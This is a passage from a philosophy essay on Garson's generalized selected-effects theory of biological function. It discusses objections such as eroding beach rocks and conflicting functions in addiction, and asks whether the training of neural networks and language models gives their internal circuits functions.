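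However, the network's functions would then depend on facts outside its training. Suppose a computer fault produced a program exactly like gradient descent, without anyone having written or copied it, and this program trained a network identical to an ordinary one. The program would have no function, so its network could not inherit any. If training is a form of selection, which is a separate question, both networks would have the same functions under GSE, because their training would have been the same.

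The two theories could also disagree about a single ordinary network. Suppose a network learns to diagnose a disease from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, because most patients with the disease went to that hospital. If training counts as selection and kept certain inner states because they detected the mark, then according to GSE their function is to detect the mark. If the states instead inherit their functions from what the designers wanted, their function is to help detect the disease, and they will fail to perform it at other hospitals. This resembles the disagreement about the addict's synapses.

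### Functions that conflict

Harriet Fagerberg objected in 2022 that GSE gives traits conflicting functions. She thinks that within-lifetime selection may well create functions of some kind, but that they differ from evolved functions and need their own theory. If she is right, distinguishing the two is not arbitrary, and the parity argument fails.

One of her examples is an antibody that attacks healthy tissue. Antibodies evolved to attack foreign substances. But in diseases such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, B cells that bind the body's own tissue can multiply, mutate and undergo selection as B cells do during an infection. On GSE, the resulting antibodies have the function of attacking that tissue, so when they attack it, they perform this function and violate their evolved one.

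Fagerberg's main example is addiction. Garson already accepts that in addiction a new function, such as pursuing cocaine, can conflict with what the brain's reward system evolved to do. Fagerberg concentrates on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that, on one influential theory, evolved to restrain inappropriate impulses. If selection has changed this region in an addict so that it helps to produce drug-taking, it does so by failing to restrain the impulse to take the drug, so the same effect is both a function and a dysfunction.

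She distinguishes the addict's case, which involves only one effect, from the harmless case of a trait whose two functions are different effects. A male fiddler crab's large claw, for example, serves both to impress and to fight. If it looks impressive but has a weak grip, it performs one function and fails at the other.

GSE also has the odd implication that curing an addiction can cause a dysfunction. Suppose a surgeon cures an addict by altering the brain so that the reward system works as it did before the addiction. On GSE, the reward system now fails to perform the function it acquired during the addiction. Fagerberg doubts that any biologist would call this a dysfunction.

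Garson replies to the charge of conflict by arguing, first, that conflicts between functions are an interesting consequence of the theory and not a defect. Nobody would reject a theory of how people form beliefs because it implied that someone could have two contradictory beliefs. Second, he argues that the traditional theory allows conflicts too, because natural selection can act at several levels. Sexual aggression in water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds, may help individual males to reproduce but harm their groups. A trait could therefore have one function from selection among individuals and a contrary one from selection among groups. Garson adds that Millikan's theory allows a phrase like "pass the salt" to have a derived function that conflicts with its direct one, for example when the speaker is sarcastic.

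Fagerberg's objection is that a single effect is both right and wrong, so the comparison with beliefs, which involves two incompatible states, does not quite answer it. But there is no contradiction as long as one says which function the effect performs and which it violates. An employee whose two managers give incompatible orders can obey one only by disobeying the other. Garson's reply about levels of selection is better, although biologists disagree about how often selection acts on groups. The antibody example avoids that difficulty and also shows that the copying condition does not prevent such conflicts. B cells copy their antibody genes, so by Millikan's definition an antibody can acquire the function of attacking healthy tissue without any appeal to retention.

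The cured addict is a harder case for Garson. If the surgeon removes the synapses that selection had favoured, Garson can say that nothing is left that is supposed to produce drug-taking. But if a medicine only blocks these synapses, they remain but can no longer do what they were selected for, so on GSE they are malfunctioning. He could accept this, since a doctor may have good reason to make something fail, but it is an awkward result for a theory that is supposed to agree with how biologists talk. A traditional theorist could avoid it by adopting Neander's narrower definition, but would then have to give up the specific direct functions that antibodies acquire during an infection.

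## Rocks on a beach, and what makes a collection a population

GSE is also supposed to agree with biologists about which things have no functions. The example that has caused it the most trouble, given by Kingsbury in 2008, is a beach where some rocks are harder than others. The waves wear the soft rocks away faster, until only hard ones remain. The hard rocks have outlasted the soft ones because they resist erosion, so GSE seems to imply that their hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Yet nobody would say that a hard rock has malfunctioned if the sea wears it away. Philosophers call this the liberality problem, because the theory seems too liberal in attributing functions.

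Rocks on a beach can erode for thousands of years, whereas the contest between two axons on a mouse's muscle fibre ends within about two weeks. If the surviving axon's connection acquires a function and the surviving rock does not, the reason cannot be that the rock had too little time.

### Copies without functions

The traditional theory excludes the rocks because nothing copies them, but some lifeless things do make copies. As a clay crystal grows, its new layers repeat the pattern of the old ones, including the flaws, and if the crystal splits, both pieces can keep growing in the same pattern. Bedau (1991) argued in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* that such crystals could undergo natural selection in a world without life, where nothing has a function.

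Kenneth Schaffner gave a similar example in 1993. A machine clones ball bearings by duplicating those that fall into certain gaps. Through an accident of the machine's design, smooth bearings are more likely than rough ones to fall in, and after a while most of the bearings are smooth. Their smoothness helped them multiply, but Schaffner thinks we would not want to say it has a function. Garson concludes that both theories need a further restriction, whether or not they require copying.

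Tim Lewens drew a different conclusion in a 2004 book. He distinguished selection among things that multiply from mere sorting, in which some things stay and others go. He argued that a selected-effects theorist has no principled way to treat functions that come from sorting as less real, and he thought that trying to separate real functions from "as-if" ones was "probably a waste of time". According to a review by Wouters, Lewens also noticed that talk of functions does not match the distinction between selection and sorting. People do not talk about the functions of clay crystals, which undergo selection, but such talk can be helpful when chemists put millions of random molecules through a series of tests and keep the few that work as drugs, which is only sorting. Lewens inferred that talk of functions is useful because of a thing's internal structure. Wouters wonders why he then still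 defined functions by the process that produced them.

Garson does not accept that rocks have functions, though he says his reason is not that the idea is counterintuitive. He wants his definition to identify whatever process lies behind biologists' use of the word "function", and biologists attribute proper functions to hearts, male jealousy and the V-formation of flying birds, but not to rocks, clouds or hurricanes. A rock can be useful, for instance by containing valuable minerals, but nothing has gone wrong with a rock that contains none. If a definition implies that such a rock is malfunctioning, Garson takes that as evidence that the definition has identified the wrong process.

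### Rocks that rub together

Garson answered the beach example by arguing that scattered rocks are not a population, because how fast one rock erodes makes no difference to a rock further along the beach. He took his idea of a population from the philosopher Roberta Millstein, who applied it to effects on survival and reproduction. He had to extend it to things that affect only how long others last in order to include synapses. In a review of Garson's 2019 book, Matteo Colombo pointed out that without this extension, neurons would not form populations either.

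Karen Neander then suggested a small change to the example. Suppose the rocks lie in a pile and the waves make them rub together. The hard rocks now help wear down the soft ones, so the rocks do affect one another, and GSE again implies that they have functions.

Garson replied that the members of a population must also be densely linked. He used a measure from John Matthewson, called linkage, which is the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. For a group of n members with k interacting pairs,

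linkage = k / [n(n − 1)/2]

Ten rocks can form 45 pairs. If 18 of those pairs touch, the linkage is 18/45, or 0.4. Garson puts the linkage at nearly 1 for synapses that compete for a single muscle fibre, because each one's success affects all the others. So far the measure gives the result he wants.

However, his figure for a region of the hippocampus is only about 0.08, which makes the ten rocks look more like a population than the neurons do. Linkage depends heavily on group size. Each rock in Garson's pile touches 3.6 others on average. In a pile of 100 rocks with the same average, the linkage would be about 0.04. Roloff (2023) observes in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* that just three rocks have a linkage of 1 if they all touch one another.

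Garson also states the requirement as interaction with many other members, not just a few. This version suits the hippocampus better. In a group of 100,000 neurons, a linkage of 0.08 would mean that each neuron affects about 8,000 others, whereas a rock in a pile can touch only a handful. But rocks can easily be made to interact with many others too. Brandon Conley, reviewing Garson's book, imagined a machine that shakes a large container of rocks so hard that they fly about and wear each other down, and Peter Schulte imagined rocks smashing together as they roll down a mountain. Bourrat (2021) argues in *Function, persistence, and selection* that the same can happen on a beach if the rocks are small enough for each wave to lift and mix them. These rocks would form a population, while a pile of larger rocks next to them would not.

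Requiring dense linkage also excludes too much. Bourrat notes that in many biological models of evolution, organisms interact only with their neighbours. Some of these models explain how altruism can evolve, which it cannot do if everyone interacts with everyone else. Biologists still regard the organisms in such models as a population. Garson now accepts that linkage, though an important feature of populations, does not exclude the rocks.

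Conley, who thinks that derived functions already cover most of the cases that motivate GSE, suggested that populations might have to be defined partly by reproduction. This would explain why biologists do not treat two interacting species as one population, but it would also bring back the reproduction requirement that Garson set out to remove.

### Competition and common resources

Schulte's own 2021 proposal keeps retention but requires the members of a population to compete. One individual competes with another if it lowers the other's chances of lasting or reproducing by doing something that raises its own. Garson illustrates this with two hungry mice, Kaila and Freddy, who run towards the same food pellet. If Kaila gets there first, the same act feeds her and leaves Freddy hungry. If she instead falls off a ledge and injures him, they are not competing, because the fall doesn't help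 her.

The rocks in the tumbler are like the mouse that falls off the ledge. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and wears down a little itself. Schulte's condition therefore excludes the pile, the tumbler and the rockfall. The condition depends on what happens in a collision, so the rocks would still fail it if they collided more often.

Garson accepts the basic idea but makes two changes. He thinks the condition is too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it helps itself and harms others, but he does not regard that as competition. He argues that real competition requires a limited resource, so that one individual's use of it leaves less for the other. He also thinks the condition is too narrow, because members of a population can help one another get a resource as well as deprive one another of it. For example, animals at a pool may drink less than they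 need, or join forces to drive off another species.

His 2024 definition still ties functions to differential reproduction or retention in a population, but it also defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing. They must do this by using common resources and thereby affecting one another's ability to use them.

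The wording of the new definition is still not quite right. An animal that fouls the pool while drinking affects the others' ability to use the water, so under the definition this is the kind of effect that makes a group a population. This matters little, because animals that share a pool would normally be a population anyway.

The words "of the same type" have caused more difficulty. Roloff had objected that Schulte's condition would put different species into one population. For example, a predator improves its own chances by eating its prey, and birds and crabs may compete for the same food on a tidal shore. Garson's appeal to common resources separates most predators from their prey, but the birds and crabs share a resource, so only the requirement of a common type keeps them in separate populations.

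Dussault (2026) argues in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* that this requirement fails however one reads it. If it simply stipulates that competition between species does not count, it is as arbitrary as the copying condition. On a more principled reading, competition between species does count, and organisms acquire functions by outlasting members of another species. Dussault would restrict functions to processes involving "selection for service", presumably selection of an item for what it does for something else. A synapse might meet this condition because it does something for the animal, whereas a rock's staying hard does nothing for anything else. The restriction would, however, add a new condition to a theory that was attractive mainly because it had removed one.

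Roloff also asks where a population ends. When two connections in an animal's brain compete, the relevant population seems to be just those two. But both depend on the survival of the animal, which competes with other animals, so the population might have to include the neurons in all their brains. In a group that large, many neurons last longer than the surviving connection, so saying that it outlasted others no longer explains much. Roloff doubts that any general rule about boundaries would pick out only those two connections. Garson's 2024 definition partly answers this, because a resource can set the boundary. Two connections that depend on the growth factor from one receiving cell form a definite group. But animals in the same field also share its food, and the definition does not specify which resource to consider.

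### Whether the choice of population is arbitrary

Bourrat objects to the whole strategy. Biologists use the word "population" in several ways, some of which do not require interaction. An ecologist may call all the wolves in Idaho a population. Richard Lewontin held in 1970 that natural selection occurs when two strains of bacteria divide at different rates in more broth than they can use, even though neither strain affects the other. Elliott Sober wrote that two plants at the edge of a desert may struggle against each other without interacting, in the sense that they differ in how well they withstand drought. The simplest textbook models of natural selection also leave out interaction. So Garson, who rejected the copying condition as arbitrary, seems to have replaced it with an arbitrary choice among definitions.

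Bourrat prefers to accept that the rocks have functions and call those functions uninteresting. He cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who in 1989 described the weathering of granite as natural selection. Most of the minerals turn to clay while the quartz grains survive, and the result is a beach. This kind of selection can achieve very little. The remaining rocks may be harder on average than the original ones, but without some other change, none is harder than the hardest original rock. B cells have no such limit, because successful cells multiply and their descendants mutate again.

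Bourrat suggests measuring how much of the change in a group is due to selection, and attributing functions in degrees accordingly. Resisting erosion would then be a very weak function of a rock's hardness, and pumping blood a strong function of the heart. But he expects selection to explain little of the change wherever things merely persist, as synapses do. His proposal therefore solves the problem of the rocks, but it also makes the functions of synapses weak. Bourrat acknowledges that if those functions are used to explain how an animal represents food, representation will also come in degrees.

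Garson admits that he had not justified his choice. He now argues that functions are supposed to be independent of anyone's interests, since otherwise they could not help explain what minds are or show that a disease is more than a condition people dislike. If a population were defined as the wolves inside a boundary, somebody would have to decide whether to draw it around northern Idaho or around North America. Whether wolves affect one another does not depend on such a decision. Garson thinks any borderline cases are no worse than those of baldness.

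This is a good argument against arbitrary boundaries, but it does not support the rest of the definition. Rocks that collide in a tumbler affect one another whether or not anyone is interested in them. Mind-independence therefore justifies requiring some causal interaction, which Neander's pile already has, but it does not justify requiring interaction through common resources.

A better reason to require interaction may be that it makes one member's survival depend on the others. A hard rock on its own stretch of beach would have lasted just as long without any soft rocks, so comparing it with them does not help explain why it is still there. By contrast, whether the weaker axon on a muscle fibre stays or withdraws depends on what its rival does. But this reason does not support the appeal to resources either, since a rock's survival in a tumbler also depends on how hard the other rocks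 are.

### Ecosystems

Garson hoped that GSE would apply to some parts of ecosystems, which do not reproduce but can last for different lengths of time. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, conclude that it probably does not. The 2024 definition seems to require ecosystems that exist at the same time and compete for something, such as space. This could happen if two parts of a forest, each with its own dominant tree and the species that depend on it, expanded by displacing each other. But Dussault and Bouchard know of no documented case.

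The usual examples are of one ecosystem replacing another. Over geological time, ecosystems dominated by vascular plants (those with water-carrying tissue) displaced earlier ones made up of simpler plants, microbes and lichens. But the species may have changed one at a time, each responding to its own opportunities, so that the old ecosystem gradually turned into the new one without competing with it. Dussault and Bouchard think that counting this as selection would go against the spirit of GSE. The point also matters for a neural network, because training overwrites its earlier weights.

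They have a second reason, which would remain even if ecosystems did compete. Ecologists mostly use functions to explain how an ecosystem keeps working, rather than why a species is there. In Samoa, many trees depend on fruit-eating animals to spread their seeds. Cyclones in the early 1990s killed about 90 percent of one species of flying fox but less than 10 percent of another, and species that had previously spread fewer seeds took over. Ecologists consider a species that could take over important before it has done anything, but under GSE it has no function until its contribution has helped to keep it there. Lightning provides about 5 to 8 percent of nitrogen fixation, but ecosystems' need for nitrogen does not cause lightning, so lightning could never have a function under GSE.

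Dussault and Bouchard call this a minor cause for concern, which would grow if other fields turned out to use "function" as ecologists do. They do not regard it as a refutation, because Garson accepts that biologists use the word in more than one sense. The restriction was meant to exclude rocks, but it probably also excludes ecosystems, one of the cases that had made a broader theory attractive.

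### A condition made partly to fit

Garson has a principled reason, independent of the rock example, to require that members affect one another, since otherwise every connection that grows stronger through use would acquire a function. The appeal to common resources looks more like an adjustment to the counterexamples. This is not a fault in itself by Garson's own method, because he thinks a definition should follow biologists' usage. But a traditional theorist could defend the copying condition in the same way, so the question becomes which condition follows that usage better.

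A test for populations based on common resources handles synapses better than one based on copying, but it does not reliably exclude lifeless things. Clay crystals in the same stream may draw on the same dissolved minerals, so that one crystal's growth leaves less for the others. If so, Bedau's crystals are a population and their features can have functions. Whether Schaffner's ball bearings are a population depends on whether a bearing in a gap keeps others out. Rocks on a beach could also be a population. Suppose the beach has a few crevices that the waves cannot reach, and flat rocks slip into them and leave no room for the rest. The flat rocks last longer because they take up limited shelter that the others could have used. Garson might answer that a rock does not really "use" a crevice, but he would have to explain what using something involves without relying on the idea of a function.

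The condition also excludes some things that ought to have functions. If Sober's desert plants share no water, light or pollinators, they are not a population, so under GSE a waxy coating that has kept generations of them alive does not have the function of retaining water. It does have that function under the traditional theory, so the case is a counterexample to Garson's claim that GSE preserves every function that exists under the traditional theory. Real plants of one species usually share something, so the problem will rarely arise in practice.

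Garson's definition is therefore useful as a test, although neither passing nor failing it is conclusive. Applied to any process, it requires a yes to each of these questions:

1. Are there several things of the same type, existing at the same time?
2. Do they use a common resource, so that one's use of it makes it harder or easier for the others to use it?
3. Does this affect how long the others last, or how many copies they leave?
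4. Did some of them last longer or leave more copies because of something they did?

If all four answers are yes, the activity in the last question is a function. That activity doesn't have to involve the resource. Zebras are a population partly because they eat the same grass, but their stripes help them by deterring flies. None of the questions is about how long the process takes.

B cells in a germinal centre pass the test, because they compete for a limited number of T cells and those that bind the antigen better tend to get more help. Two axons on a muscle fibre compete for a limited number of sites, so they pass if one wins because of something it does and not by luck. The rat in Skinner's box is a harder case. Pressing the lever, grooming and exploring all take time, so a rat that presses more must do less of something else. But a rat can do something less often and still be as disposed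 to do it, and Skinner's apparatus recorded only the presses. If the disposition to press grew stronger while the others stayed as strong as before, the case would be like Garson's four neurons, and on his definition the pressing would have gained no new function.

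## A network trained by gradient descent on given answers

Garson's questions are hard to apply to a neural network because it is not obvious which of its parts or abilities should count as the members of a population. When a network learns from given answers, each training example includes the output that the network should produce. In next-word prediction, that output is the word that comes next in the text. A language model is trained on this task in its first phase of training, called pre-training. According to DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a model it released in December 2024, pre-training took less than two months and used 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For most of that time, each correction of the weights was based on 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, which implies roughly 240,000 corrections in total.

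If anything undergoes selection during those corrections, it could be successive versions of the whole network, individual weights, groups of weights that work together, or the network's dispositions to give particular outputs.

### Successive versions of the whole network

Each correction produces a slightly different version of the network. The new version resembles the old one, exists because of it, and would have had different weights if the old one had, so it meets the conditions Kingsbury proposed for a copy. But only one version exists at a time, and each has exactly one successor, so no version can outlast another or leave more copies, and they have nothing to compete for. Dussault and Bouchard had the same doubt about an ecosystem that gradually turns into its replacement.

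Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights without comparing the new version with the old one, and sometimes the new version is worse. A cruder method might change the weights at random, test the result against the original, and keep whichever made smaller errors. Two variants would then briefly exist side by side.

Developers do select among whole networks outside the training run. They may train several with different settings or random starting weights, save copies along the way, and keep the one that does best in tests. *The Vector Grounding Problem* makes the related point that models arguably undergo selection at least as much as other human artefacts do, because their makers choose among many designs. Such selection could give a network a function, but probably a rather general one, such as doing well on the developers' tests. It also explains little about how the network got its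 abilities, since the network would have most of them even if the developers had trained no others.

### Two weights that share one error

Weights exist side by side in large numbers. Whether they compete depends on the training rule, which a very small invented network can illustrate. Suppose it has two inputs, which are always 2 and 1, and the right answer is always 1. The network multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results:

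output = 2w₁ + w₂

Both weights start at zero. After each attempt, each of them changes by

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

where the error is the right answer minus the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first error is 1, so w₁ rises to 0.2 and w₂ to 0.1. The output is then 0.5, which halves the error. The next correction is half as large and brings the weights to 0.3 and 0.15. The error keeps halving, and the weights settle at 0.4 and 0.2. The first input now supplies 0.8 of the answer and the second supplies 0.2.

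If the second input had been the only one, its weight would have risen to 1. It stops at 0.2 because a weight grows only while there is error, and the growth of the first weight removes most of the error. The error therefore acts as a limited resource, as a growth factor may do for synapses. Under Hebb's rule, one connection's growth does not reduce another's.

The weights use a common resource, as Garson requires, but it is less clear that either affects how long the other lasts. The second weight grows less than it would have alone, but it never shrinks or disappears.

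Slightly different conditions would exclude the second weight completely. If earlier training had already raised the first weight to 0.5, there would be no error left when the second input was added, and its weight would stay at zero. A slight penalty on the sum of the weights can have the same effect. The second weight then grows at first but falls back to zero, while the first settles just below 0.5, because the first weight can produce the same output at half the size.

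Even then, training has not removed anything. A weight is a place in the network that holds a number, and the place is still there when the number is zero. The weights therefore exist together and all last equally long. Training replaces the numbers they hold. Some numbers last longer than others, but successive numbers in one place never exist together. Garson could answer that a weight of zero is in effect a lost connection. The connection might grow again, but that need not matter, since some of the axons that Turney and Lichtman saw retracting also grew back.

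### Circuits that compete during training

A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out a computation. A network can contain different circuits at once, and training can dismantle one while another remains.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, described an early example. They trained small networks on lists of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The right answer was the product of three of the numbers, always in the same positions, and the network had to learn which three. Each network had 1,000 neurons between input and output and was trained on 1,000 lists. It soon answered all of these correctly but did no better than chance on new lists. Much later, it suddenly began to get the new lists right, a pattern that researchers call grokking.

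Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed, to find out which neurons mattered. The predictions depended on a large part of the network before the sudden improvement, but afterwards on only six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two. These neurons had been about as strong as the rest until shortly before the improvement, when they grew rapidly and most of the others shrank towards zero.

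Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between two subnetworks and attribute the small number of active neurons to a penalty on large weights. But they did not prevent the small group from growing to see whether the large one would have lasted. Turney and Lichtman's laser made that kind of test possible for axons.

Later experiments did interfere with the competitors. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed two characters with their labels, then a third to be labelled. The third always matched one of the first two, though usually in different handwriting. The network could solve this by matching, finding the same character in the sequence and copying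 its label. It could also use memory, recalling the third character's label from earlier training and choosing it from the two in the sequence. To test which strategy prevailed, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels so that matching and memory gave opposite answers.

The network had both strategies between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, or roughly 94,000 and 625,000 corrections. Matching prevailed at first, and then memory replaced it. In other runs, Singh and colleagues trained first on data that only memory could solve, then switched to the ordinary data. Matching still appeared for a while if the switch came early, but it never appeared if the switch came late, which suggests that an established strategy can prevent another from forming.

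A strategy's success also affected whether it lasted. When the sequence contained the exact image of the character to be labelled, matching became easier and no longer disappeared. The same change made matching persist in a larger, 12-layer network.

However, the strategies also helped each other. They competed for the first layer but shared the second, which hardly changed as memory took over. Networks struggled to learn matching from data that only matching could solve, but they learned it quickly once Singh and colleagues gave them the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory. The competitors are hard to count because the strategies have many parts in common, unlike two axons, which are separate even when they meet on one muscle fibre. It may be better to say that two ways of using the first layer competed, and that the second layer stayed while its role changed.

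Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, provide the closest parallel to the network with two inputs. Their two-layer transformer has to guess the second member of a pair. It can memorise the usual partner, as "Turing" commonly follows "Alan" in computer science books. It can also look for an earlier occurrence of the first member in the same text and copy whatever followed it there, using a circuit called an induction head. The memorising circuit is simpler and forms first. It removes the error on the pairs it can handle, which leaves less error to train the induction head. Musat and colleagues proved that a well-established memorising circuit multiplies the training signal for the induction head by about

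r + (1 − r)v

where r is the share of cases in which the first word is too rare to memorise, and v is the share of the other cases in which a common word has an unusual partner. If both shares are 10 percent, the result is 0.19, so the induction head gets about a fifth of the signal it would get without its rival. It still forms, because memorising does nothing for the rare cases, but it forms later. Guillery's kitten was similar, in that the cells serving the closed eye stayed normal in size where the open eye could not compete.

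A three-layer transformer could form any of three induction heads, and its starting weights determined which one it formed. One of these circuits seemed to need a strong start in a part it did not use, apparently because this held back a rival circuit. If all three would have done the job equally well, the success of one over the other two resembles drift, which confers no function.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also describes a race between memorising and generalising. Near the point where the outcome changed, nearly every network either developed an induction head or went on to memorise. Slowing only the generalising circuit's learning moved that point, as expected if the circuits were racing.

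Circuits therefore come closest to passing Garson's test. Some coexist, draw on the same error and the same parts of the network, and displace or delay one another. How well they reduce the error affects which ones last. But these networks were all small and performed simple tasks, and the experiments do not show how much of a large language model consists of circuits that outlasted a rival. On Garson's theory, a circuit that never had a rival would get no function from its training, however useful it was.

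It can also be hard to tell why a circuit is there. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that copying a repeated name was harmful early in training, when the computation that later suppresses wrong answers was still weak. More generally, some computations that were harmful at first became useful as other parts of the network developed. Someone who looked only at the finished network might assume that training had always kept such a computation for its present effect, so a selected-effects theorist would have to look at earlier stages as well.

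### Dispositions to give the right answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities add up to 1. Its dispositions to continue the opening of *Anna Karenina* with "way", "home" or "fashion" therefore coexist and compete for a fixed total. When training makes "way" more probable, the combined probability of the alternatives falls. The competition is clearer here than in Skinner's rat, whose other dispositions might have stayed as strong as before. The losing dispositions never reach zero, but they can become negligible.

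The difficulty is whether the winning disposition gains ground because of anything it has done. In the usual method, the correction pushes the score behind each word's probability up or down by an amount proportional to

y − p

where p is the probability that the network gave the word, and y is 1 for the right word and 0 for all the others. If the network gave "way" a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999. If it gave "way" a probability of 0.9, the push is only 0.1. The disposition gets the most help when it has done worst. Selection works differently, since even a very good variant spreads slowly while it is rare.

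The network also does not need to have produced "way", because the text supplies the word. By contrast, a rat has to press the lever before food can strengthen its pressing, and a model trained by reward has to try an answer before the reward can strengthen it. For outputs, training on given answers looks much more like instruction than selection.

### What the given answer leaves open

The given answer specifies what the network should output but not which circuits, such as induction heads, should produce it. The network's outputs could therefore be instructed while its circuits undergo something closer to selection.

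Suppose each input in the two-input network now reaches the output through two weights in a row, so the strength of each path is the product of its two weights. The correction to each weight depends on the other weight in the same path, so a path whose weights are both zero never grows, however useful it would be. If all four weights start at 0.1 and the learning rate is very small, the paths end up with strengths of about 0.47 and 0.07. The first input then supplies 93 percent of the answer, compared with 80 percent in the original network. If the weights start at 0.01, it supplies 99 percent. Each path grows in proportion to its current strength, much as a population does, and the stronger path leaves little error for the weaker one to correct.

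This kind of training can only strengthen paths that already do something, so the random starting weights provide the variants, much as the random joining of gene segments provides varied antibodies. The comparison is limited because gradient descent also changes what a path does while strengthening it, whereas an antigen does not direct the mutations in a B cell.

Goldstein and Levinstein disregard this directedness because training, like natural selection, provides a goal. That reason seems insufficient, since a teacher who dictates the right answer also provides a goal, but the pupil does not give that answer because earlier answers of that kind succeeded. A better reason to discount directedness is that selection does not need blind variation, as Garson accepts for synapses.

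Gradient descent calculates each correction before the new weights have had any effect, but later corrections can reverse it. If a change helps with one example and does harm on the next hundred, the corrections from those examples will tend to undo it. How much of a change remains after thousands of corrections depends partly on its effects in the meantime, so those effects may explain why it persists, even if calculation explains how it first arose.

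This reply explains how effects can matter without blind variation, but it does not show that there is a population, because a change can survive later corrections without displacing anything.

### Stabilization without rivals

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea offers an account that does not require a population. As Landau and Keren summarize his view in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the functions relevant to representation can arise through learning, design and stabilization as well as evolution. The key condition is that internal states reliably help guide the system's successful behaviour. In learning, feedback can stabilize a pattern of behaviour because the pattern succeeds, whether or not it has outlasted another pattern.

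The network with two inputs fits this description. Its weights stay at 0.4 and 0.2 because together they give the right answer. Any pair of weights that left an error would keep changing. This explanation does not require a rival, so on Shea's view, single weights and uncontested circuits could contribute to functions that Garson's theory does not recognise.

Shea accepts that an accidental double of a living person, like the one Millikan imagined, would have no settled representations at first, but could acquire them once it began to interact with its environment and learn from feedback. *The Vector Grounding Problem* applies the same reasoning to an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. The network would behave like the trained one, but its internal states would have no functions. Even brief further training would begin to establish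 them. On this view, the length of pre-training is no obstacle, since a small part of it could be enough.

The account may be too liberal. Wojciech Kryszak raised a related worry in a comment on Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's blog post about their paper. Engineers tune a PID controller, a simple device that can keep a temperature or speed steady, choosing its settings because they produce successful behaviour. Kryszak asks what distinguishes such a device from a trained network. Shea could reply that a controller's parts do have functions, since people designed it for a purpose. Accepting that would be much less odd than giving functions to rocks.

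Garson's examples of the seizure and the electrified grip are harder to accept. Shea can exclude the seizure if it results from Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections whether or not anything succeeds. But the man's grip persists because of its effect, so to exclude it, one has to explain why letting current through is not a success. For a network, the standard of success is clear because the programmers have chosen an error measure. But if the functions depend on that choice, they may come from the programmers' purposes after all.

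### Functions about words and functions about the world

Even if pre-training gives a language model functions, they may concern only text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions it serves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training selects internal states and stabilizes their roles, and that some of these roles concern things outside language. Their most straightforward argument is about later training, in which people prefer factually accurate answers. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the claim about pre-training alone as more tentative.

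Their main example for pre-training is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal states nevertheless carried information about every square. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a second, much simpler program could read the contents of the squares from these states with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When researchers changed the states to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that suited that board, so it evidently uses the states to predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states emerged because they made accurate predictions possible, which would give them the function of tracking the board.

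Jumbly Grindrod denies in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that predicting words is enough for a function of this kind. A model could learn to predict texts in a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing, and it would plausibly do very well. This shows that successful prediction does not guarantee a function directed at the world, but it does not rule out that prediction can sometimes produce one. Unlike the texts in the artificial language, the moves in an Othello game depend on a board.

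Grindrod also finds it odd that later training could make the difference, since it is a relatively marginal procedure and models perform impressively without it. This argument is doubtful, because how much a process contributes to performance is a poor guide to whether it confers a function. In the case of antibodies, a few weeks of selection among B cells can give a receptor a new and specific function, although the much longer evolution of the immune system accounts for most of what the receptor can do.

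Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a version of teleosemantics to an algorithm that represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding. He concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. Umeå University's announcement of a talk on the subject, also titled *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, one of the first widely used methods of this kind. Mallory's conclusion suits a system whose task is to predict words from their neighbours. The embeddings can have functions and be right or wrong without being about anything beyond text.

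Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, is more sceptical. He argues that teleosemantics gained credibility by explaining animals without language, in which selection favoured activities such as feeding and fleeing. He thinks it loses explanatory force when the standard of selection is whether language is adequate. This is a reason for caution about what a model's states represent, but a state could still have the function of helping to predict words without representing anything in the world.

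Grindrod prefers to ask whether the model's words have functions, and he can apply Millikan's theory here even though it requires copying. People keep using a word because its past uses benefited both speakers and hearers. A language model learns from a vast record of those uses, and the word's functions help explain where it appears in that record. When the model then produces the word, the result is arguably another copy in the same lineage. An ant that happens to trace the word in sand has not copied it, so its trace has no such function. Grindrod admits that the word's function explains a model's use of the word differently than it explains a human speaker's. If he is right, the words have functions much older than the model, but this does not settle whether the circuits that produce them have functions.

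### Functions from design and use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes deployment functions, which come from the purposes of a network's makers and users. A component has the function F if it contributes to the system's purpose by doing F. If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even though it was trained to predict words. An internal state that helps it do this by tracking dates has the function of tracking dates.

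According to the same abstract, Hurshman argued in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that the components of networks that nobody understands cannot get functions from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about them. The reply in the abstract is that engineers need intentions only for the whole system.

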